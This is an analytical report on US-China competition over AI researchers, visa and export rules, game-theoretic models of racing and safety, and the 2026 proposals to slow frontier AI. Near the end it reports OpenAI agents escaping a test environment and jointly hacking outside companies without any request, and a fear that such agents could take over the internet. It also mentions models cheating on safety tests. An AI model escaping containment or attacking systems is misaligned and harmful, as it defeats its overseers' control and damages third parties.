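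A study of DeepSeek's author list concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The list can't show how often that happens, because it mostly leaves out researchers who stayed in America. If 1,000 Chinese researchers went to the United States and 900 stayed, a Chinese company's staff list would include only people from the other 100. The study is much better evidence for its other conclusion, that China can now build a leading AI company mainly with people it trained itself.

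### American visas, screening and technology rules

The American rule aimed most directly at Chinese researchers is a presidential proclamation of May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports military-civil fusion. The government hasn't published a full list of these organisations, so applicants can't always tell in advance whether the rule bars them. The proclamation was still in force in November 2026, when Ma called for its repeal in the Washington Post.

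Official statements have added to the uncertainty. In May 2025 the Secretary of State promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, and three months later President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. A doctorate takes five years or more, so applicants must guess what the policy will be long after they arrive.

The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers with a job offer from an American employer. A September 2025 proclamation, initially in force for 12 months, required employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B. The immigration agency then said that the fee didn't apply to people already in the United States who switched from another visa, such as a student visa. Since most Chinese AI researchers arrive as graduate students, the fee matters less for them than the student rules do. Companies that pay their best researchers millions can easily afford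 it, but many universities can't when hiring a junior scientist from abroad. As of late September 2026, the administration had proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, Stan reports. Employers don't owe it until the government issues a final rule.

Screening continues after researchers arrive. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required federal agencies to deny grants to scientists in "malign" foreign recruitment programmes, and applicants must disclose their foreign jobs and funding. Universities with large federal research budgets must also have security programmes that cover travel and staff training. These rules replaced some of the work prosecutors had done under the China Initiative.

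Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export (a "deemed export") to the employee's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, and so is research intended for publication. BIS left deemed exports out of the licence requirements it added for advanced chips in October 2023, though older controls on chip technology still apply to Chinese staff. Most methods for training AI models aren't on the control list. The short-lived June 2026 licence requirement for two Anthropic models was much broader, and also covered foreigners inside the United States.

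The October 2022 controls also require American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. Some engineers left their jobs in China within days of the rule.

### China's efforts to recruit

China introduced its K visa in October 2025 for young foreign graduates in science and technology. Applicants don't need an employer or host in China, which in principle makes it easier to get than a US H-1B visa. The government announced it without detailed criteria, and many Chinese graduates who were struggling to find work complained online about the extra competition.

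Older programmes offer money, mostly to Chinese scientists abroad. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008, but Chinese officials stopped mentioning it because it had become notorious in Washington. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, around $420,000 to $700,000. A 2023 study in the journal *Science* found that the Thousand Talents branch for young researchers attracted very good scientists but seldom the very best. Those who returned published more than similar colleagues who stayed abroad, largely because they had more funding and bigger teams.

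The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate, but a list of ten people across all the sciences isn't evidence of a trend. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a national recruitment drive that has attracted few foreigners despite generous grants. The Carnegie Endowment counts 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China, down from 46 in 2022. Because this ratio measures where researchers live rather than how many move each year, it would change slowly even if recruitment improved.

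### Travel limits and the Manus case

Beijing has been more effective at keeping people. By May 2026 it was requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Similar limits had long applied to nuclear scientists, some university researchers and the heads of state-owned companies. According to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. It's unclear how many families the rule covers, but Bloomberg's sources expected the number to grow.

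Chinese exit rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking export rules on goods or technology in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) calls the restrictions sweeping.

Such limits can backfire. The Ukrainian site InternetUA notes in its summary of Bloomberg's report that a young engineer who expects to lose the right to travel after a promotion has a reason to leave before becoming important. Chinese AI and chip firms have also been giving engineers shares to encourage them to stay.

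The same report links officials' fears to Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore in June 2025. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

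On 27 April, in a one-sentence decision, China's planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The agency relied on 2021 rules for security reviews of foreign investment. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that Beijing could have used antitrust law or export controls but chose a mechanism it had never publicly used before. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says the ban was probably the first publicly reported one on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI.

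Meta complied. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion, and that Manus became independent again under its three founders on 1 September. Manus said it would delete some users' data from the period of Meta's ownership, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026).

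After the Manus case, an American buyer has to assume that Beijing can block the sale of a startup that has moved from China to Singapore if the founders, their families or the original technology have ties to China. Such moves had looked like a way for Chinese founders to sell to Americans. The easiest way to avoid the risk of a blocked sale is now to start the company abroad, which Beijing presumably doesn't want.

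### Do American restrictions push researchers to China?

According to Ma and Yang, the share of leading AI researchers whose first degree was from a Chinese university rose from 46% in 2022 to 57% in 2025. The share of this group working in China rose from 57% to 69% over the same period.

2022: 46% × 57% ≈ 26% of all leading researchers

2025, if only the number of Chinese graduates had grown: 57% × 57% ≈ 32%

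2025, as measured: 57% × 69% ≈ 39%

About half of the 13-point rise therefore comes from China educating more of the world's researchers, which American visa rules hardly affect. The other half comes from more of them working at home. Visa rules could explain some of that, but so could better jobs in China. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes both a push and a pull, and credits companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot with part of the pull.

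Leading Indian researchers became more likely to work in India, even though no American rule singled out Indian students as the 2020 proclamation singled out Chinese students. Nearly all the leading Indian researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in India. Leading researchers worldwide had also become less likely to work in a foreign country. The pandemic and the growth of AI jobs at home probably kept many Chinese researchers in China as well.

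Retention figures can't separate these causes, because they record someone refused a visa the same way as someone who never applied. A better study would compare students from universities affected by the 2020 proclamation with equally good students from other universities. The evidence on work visas is stronger. The economist Britta Glennon found that when H-1B visas became scarcer, American multinationals hired more people at their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China.

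Restrictions probably keep some researchers in China, mostly by stopping them from coming to America. Few researchers already in America have left because of them. Some who dislike the political climate move to another employer within the United States. One Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 wrote that Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision.

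### Does open hiring feed leaks?

Testing this claim properly would require the rates of theft among foreign and American staff, which companies don't publish. The figures from NeurIPS 2025 imply that about 3,700 of its authors were Chinese graduates working in the United States. Public cases like Linwei Ding's are very few by comparison. Many thefts surely go unnoticed, so the public cases give only a minimum, and they don't show whether Chinese employees steal more often than others.

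Knowledge more often leaks legally, through researchers who change jobs. They aren't allowed to take files, but they keep their experience. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Carnegie Mellon before co-founding Moonshot, is the obvious example, and Moonshot's success may have hurt American companies more than any stolen document. In this respect, supporters of tighter visas have a point, since visa limits can keep students from gaining that expertise in the United States.

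But the United States kept 87 of the 100 people Sheehan and Zhuang followed. If it had turned all of them away, China would have been denied ten experienced researchers, but the United States would have lost 87, many of whom would presumably have worked in China instead. Restrictions are easier to justify for people with access to model weights or unpublished chip designs than for doctoral students, and companies can limit that access without refusing to hire anyone.

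### Safety researchers

Very few people work on making advanced AI safe. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, estimated about 1,100 full-time staff worldwide, of whom 600 did technical research. The AI conference NeurIPS had 23 times as many authors that year. The estimate mostly covers American and British organisations and probably misses many academics, especially in China.

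Counts of papers give a rough idea of each country's share of AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of all AI research. Nearly 40% had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. The Observatory's definition of AI safety is broad and includes much work on small systems. More recently, Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, reported that Chinese research on the safety of advanced models more than doubled in the year to mid-2025.

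There are so few specialists that a handful of people account for most of the contact between the two countries. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting, they agreed on red lines for AI systems, such as not copying themselves without human approval. Staff from leading companies would be useful at such meetings because they know how the newest models behave, but they are also the most likely to need the Chinese government's permission to attend.

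NeurIPS opened a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because many researchers couldn't get American visas to attend in San Diego. Will Knight of Wired found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at that year's conference, about 3%, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. The share was about the same in 2024, so collaboration continues on a small scale.

Researchers can do some safety work without travelling. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro using its published weights, and Chinese researchers can read American papers on detecting deception in models. Informal conversation is harder to replace, because a researcher may explain in person why a safety test failed, or admit that a model cheated on it, long before anyone is willing to write that down.

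Governments also have reasons to limit some joint projects. Research on how to make a model refuse dangerous requests can reveal how to break the refusals, and work that makes models more reliable can also make them more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, suggests starting with shared safety protocols and ways to verify what another country is doing with its AI. Neither would require a country to hand over a model. But verification tools may have to run on advanced chips, and the engineers who understand those chips best are subject to American technology controls or Chinese travel limits.

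## What models and games say about racing and safety

Rivalry can lead AI developers to cut safety work, but formal models don't show that it must. Whether it does depends mostly on how close the rivals are and how much each dislikes losing. Researchers have done few experiments with human players, and none described here compares developers with and without a rival.

A race between the United States and China would probably shorten the time for safety research and draw resources away from it, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the lost time would affect even careful developers, because safety researchers use current AI systems in their work. If a race halves the time before the next generation arrives, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation.

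### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
3. The team with the highest score wins, where score = capability − safety.
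4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others each get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has 0.9, and both know this. If A took full precautions, its score would be 0.2, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.7. A therefore has to lower its own safety until B has nothing to gain by overtaking. If A's safety is s and its lead in capability is Δ, B can match A's score with a safety level of s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to B, and letting A win is worth (1 − e) × s. The two are equal when

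s = Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5, A can choose 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

The same two teams behave more safely when they know less. If μ is 1.5, the enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, a team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability. A then wins with a safety level of 0.6, and the risk is 40%. If neither team knows its own capability either, cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, but with n teams the added risk lowers the team's expected payoff by ε ÷ n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ ÷ (e × n), which is 0.75 here, for a risk of 25%.

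The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities when μ is 1.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. But more teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

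*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of competitors with a different argument. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Both models assume that safety work slows development. This is true of a long test before release, but less true of work that also makes an AI system more reliable and so easier to sell.

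### Luck, safer technology and desperate followers

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−m × lead</sup>)

Here e is the mathematical constant, the lead is the difference in score, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

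Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. States that learn they are far apart in capabilities compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners on safety. Whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy also depends on m. In the main example, it is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

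They illustrate the first effect with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of the American build-up. They chose this example to fit the model, so it does not test the model.

The outcome of the AI race probably depends more on effort than on chance, since developers can predict fairly well that more compute will give a better model. If so, publishing scores that show rivals a few months apart could add to the pressure to race.

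Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that choose when to use a technology as well as how carefully. Each state learns over time and can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. In this model, making a technology safer can raise total risk, because states become willing to use versions they had avoided.

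In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. When each use of the most powerful version of the technology carries a disaster risk above about 20%, neither state uses it until it has fully mastered the technology. If safety research brings that risk below about 17%, both use it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster jumps. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall chance, because both states are already using it. Safety research can therefore raise the total risk, but Stafford and colleagues also find that it is more likely to reduce it when enmity is high, because states are then reckless anyway.

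In the model, a follower that is far behind waits, because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. A follower that hates losing and has a weaker technology that might still win will deploy early, before it understands the risks. If that follower catches up, the danger falls because it can reach the same performance more safely.

### When restraint pays

In evolutionary models, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more rather than calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, safe developers move at speed 1 and pay for precautions, while unsafe ones move at a higher speed, v, but lose everything with probability p.

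Take a short race in which the prize is far larger than anything earned on the way, and count winnings per unit of time. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones expect half the prize multiplied by v × (1 − p), so both do better by being safe if

p > 1 − 1/v

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Copying favours safety only if a safe developer earns more on average against an even mix of the two types, which requires

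p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off without it. Below 33%, the group also benefits from faster development, so a rule against all risk-taking would give up some of that benefit.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues used this race in 2022 to study voluntary commitments. Developers could promise to act safely or refuse, and only those who broke a promise were penalized. This gave good results in all the short races they studied, whereas penalizing every risky act sometimes blocked useful innovation. The result depends on someone being able to detect and punish a breach, because an unenforceable promise leaves the payoffs unchanged. No court can enforce a promise between the United States and China.

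Restraint can also survive without penalties if a disaster would ruin everyone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Any model ahead of that knowledge creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, and keeping pace with safety knowledge would raise them by 10%, then racing is worth less to both firms than keeping pace once its annual disaster risk exceeds about 10%.

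The firms race when risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide new models for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The authors think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise finds that, under some conditions, a moratorium serves even a selfish country better than racing. The governments would still have to believe the danger is serious, since an official who puts the risk of disaster at 1% has much less reason to hold back than one who puts it at 30%.

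### Do chip controls buy time for safety?

Supporters of export controls often argue that a longer American lead would let American companies slow down when a model looks dangerous. The Armstrong formula supports this argument, since doubling Δ doubles the leader's safety level, up to the maximum of 1. But Δ is the leader's gap over the second team, so if the runner-up is another American company, slowing China does not increase it. The leading American developers are often closer to one another than to the best Chinese one, which is a serious weakness in the argument unless Washington also limits competition among American companies.

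Controls may also increase enmity. If they raise the lead from 0.30 to 0.36 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the leader's safety level stays at 0.6.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the argument in months. A follower six months behind advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. If the leader stops, diffusion dries up as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than six months:

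catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured at the moment the leader stops. If δ is 13% and u is 3.9, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up.

In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both sides race and 29% if the leader spends those 12 months on safety research instead of more powerful models. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches the goal, for example because it can then stop the other. If the follower carries on to the end, the figures are 99% and 94%. A lead then does very little to reduce the risk, because the follower can still cause the catastrophe. The high starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the differences between these percentages are more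 useful than the percentages themselves.

Theft works against export controls by speeding up diffusion. In a simplified version of Gan's model, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the time the follower needs to catch up. Guarding secrets can therefore be as useful as restricting chips, if a 10% cut is equally feasible in diffusion and in the follower's research.

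The two policies also reinforce each other. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats independent development, theft and distillation as separate routes to the same capability, whose rates add. Suppose a follower would take a year on average through its own work, two years through theft and two years through distillation. The combined rate is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 a year, so the average wait is six months.

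| Measure | Combined rate a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6 months |
| Stop all theft | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Halve the follower's own speed | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Both | 1.0 | 12 months |

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The calculation also assumes the routes are independent, which is doubtful because a company with few chips can make less use of stolen weights.

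Whether China would gamble in response to a longer American lead depends on the conditions Stafford and colleagues describe. Its developers are only four to eight months behind on most measures, and relations are poor, so China is more like the capable, frustrated follower in their model than one that has given up. But the model assumes that whoever builds the technology first wins outright. A company selling chatbots can do well in second place, so it has much less reason to take a desperate risk. The danger of a Chinese gamble would be greater if Beijing came to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the other.

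A follower's shortage of chips could also make an agreement easier to keep. In Gan's model, both countries pause and watch each other for cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a secret programme would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The countries need more monitoring as that time shrinks, and in the main example the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could never start at the original monitoring cost.

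*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower gives up the dangerous technology. When the prize is large, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them. A policy of keeping the lead as large as possible could therefore make the bargain unworkable.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it. A rival that feared permanent defeat could corrupt a training run by cyberattack, disable the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Because each side knows this, neither should make an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and think it already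 exists to some extent. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments agree which acts would count as escalation and build large data centres away from cities.

If the argument is right, a longer lead is less valuable than it looks, because it gives the follower more reason to attack. Large clusters are also easy targets.

One weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but sabotage has to come before the other side succeeds. The saboteur therefore needs to know how close its rival is, which Jason Ross Arnold calls an observability problem in a 2025 essay. Satellites can find data centres but can't show better training methods, and DeepSeek's progress surprised many people who were watching Chinese AI closely. A state may miss a breakthrough and act too late, or start a war over a breakthrough that never happened.

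Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, then rivals have a strong reason to attack before it arrives. They see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer restraint if it trusted the other to hold back too. In such a dilemma, verification is more useful than threats.

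A Lowy Institute article argues that deterrence is unlikely to work at all, because states may see certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Its idea of a "suicide region" comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), whose model assumes two identical players that cannot choose how much to spend on safety. The conclusion is much weaker if there is a clear leader or if governments fear disaster more than coming second.

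### Games with human players

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies while AI advances over several rounds. Its organisers, including Ross Gruetzemacher and Shahar Avin, described 43 games played over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races tended to destabilise the games. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and cybersecurity had a large effect on who led.

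These are the facilitators' observations, not results from a controlled experiment. The organisers also wrote the rules for how AI develops and what can go wrong, so the outcomes partly reflect their views. The game is better evidence of what players overlook or find difficult than of how likely a race is to end badly.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 338 people played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or Unsafe and moved 1.5 steps for a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The winner's risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

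The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

The payoffs may explain the first result. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, who reused the game, give the prize as 100 points and the payoff from a round in which both players are safe as 1 point. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe tie and expect 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a safe rival wins outright, gets 2.4 points for that round and has a setback risk of only a ninth of the maximum:

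at 90%: (100 + 8 + 2.4) × 0.90 ≈ 99 points

at 60%: (100 + 8 + 2.4) × 0.93 ≈ 103 points

A small lead is worth taking at either level, provided that the rival doesn't respond.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter, which fits the idea in the title that falling behind makes people reckless. But the evidence for this is weak, because the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence that players respond to a rival's behaviour is stronger, though the researchers planned neither analysis in advance.

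Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that having one makes people act less safely. A direct test would give some participants the same choices without a rival. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas people fear an AI disaster that would hurt both sides.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game in place of people. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded quite differently to their opponents. Some could state the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, and changing the required answer format could change the models' later moves. Simulated players make it practical to run thousands of races, but their choices are poor evidence of what a company or government would do.

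## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

Competition has weakened some of the safety promises of American AI companies, but some companies have still paused work. OpenAI halted part of its training twice in 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model, and the heads of most leading companies backed a call to slow down. How far they could slow depends largely on China. American developers could slow down by giving up some of their lead, or the two governments could agree on limits that each can verify. So far the governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and made general statements about human control.

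### Safety policies with a clause about rivals

The large developers publish policies on the safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, part of the policy depends on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed condition. If another developer builds or releases a model with such abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios.

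Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every company adopts them. It says that Google's own adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt them, but it sets no test for deciding whether they have.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Time magazine reported that under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

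This reasoning is sound for some dangers but poor for others. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one model without safeguards, so strict safeguards at OpenAI achieve little if an equally capable model elsewhere has none. But if developers might lose control of their systems, every unsafe system adds to the danger. If two systems each had an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be 19%. A competitor's carelessness therefore does not justify a developer's own. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not rise should rule out such carelessness, but OpenAI itself judges whether the requirement is met.

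### Washington's use of the China argument

American officials have often cited China when they removed or opposed AI rules. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests of very large models. The Trump administration titled its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. In December the president ordered a campaign against state AI laws, saying the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". When the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government might ever have to pause AI, he answered that China might not pause too. These officials also saw the rules as a burden on business, so China may have been an additional argument rather than the deciding one.

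On 12 June 2026 the same administration's Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement for foreign users, which led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the government's security concerns as undefined. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the reported trigger was the ability to find serious software flaws without human help, and an Anthropic model had found such flaws in every major operating system and browser.

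Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no claim under their contracts. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the models were unavailable for about 20 days and that the government then restricted OpenAI's newest model too. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a de facto licensing system, although a presidential order that month had promised a voluntary one.

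Officials could act within days because BIS already had the power under export law and didn't need a vote in Congress. But export law controls who may receive a technology and has little to do with how carefully a company develops it. The order didn't stop Anthropic from training stronger models in the meantime. It did show that the US government would accept a large commercial cost to American companies when officials saw a security threat, which we would not expect from the race argument alone.

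### The employees' letter

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the same day that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

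A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures after a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories were mainly worried about AI that automates AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing such work if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

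OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said that AI may at some point speed up its own development so much that the world needs to control the pace. The letter's plan for future tools was easy to support because it required no immediate sacrifice from the company. The plan also left open whether China would take part, on the reasonable view that nobody can negotiate a limit until there is a way to check compliance.

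### What Amodei would slow

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that the agents in the OpenAI incident had worked together on attacks that nobody had requested. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

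His plan has three parts:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
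3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators would see training as well as finished models, which matters because a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

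On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model much stronger than its predecessors to help build the next one. The wait would give researchers time to find faults before the model could pass them on to its successor.

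Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work and delayed its next model by six weeks, to January.

Slowing down would not have prevented every recent failure. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the Hugging Face attack on the decision to switch off safeguards inside a badly isolated test environment. A company can build better isolation however fast it develops models. Amodei would presumably reply that people make such mistakes more often when models improve faster than the staff can learn how they behave.

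### How long a slowdown the lead allows

In the September essay, Amodei thinks American companies should slow down only by as much as democracies lead China, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted at length in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He expects projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to take the risks that American companies avoid and, if they survive those risks, to gain military dominance, for example through AI-driven drones.

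Amodei therefore combines the slowdown with stricter controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres. Anthropic had argued in May for keeping China short of compute, and the November essay still favours "holding the line on export controls".

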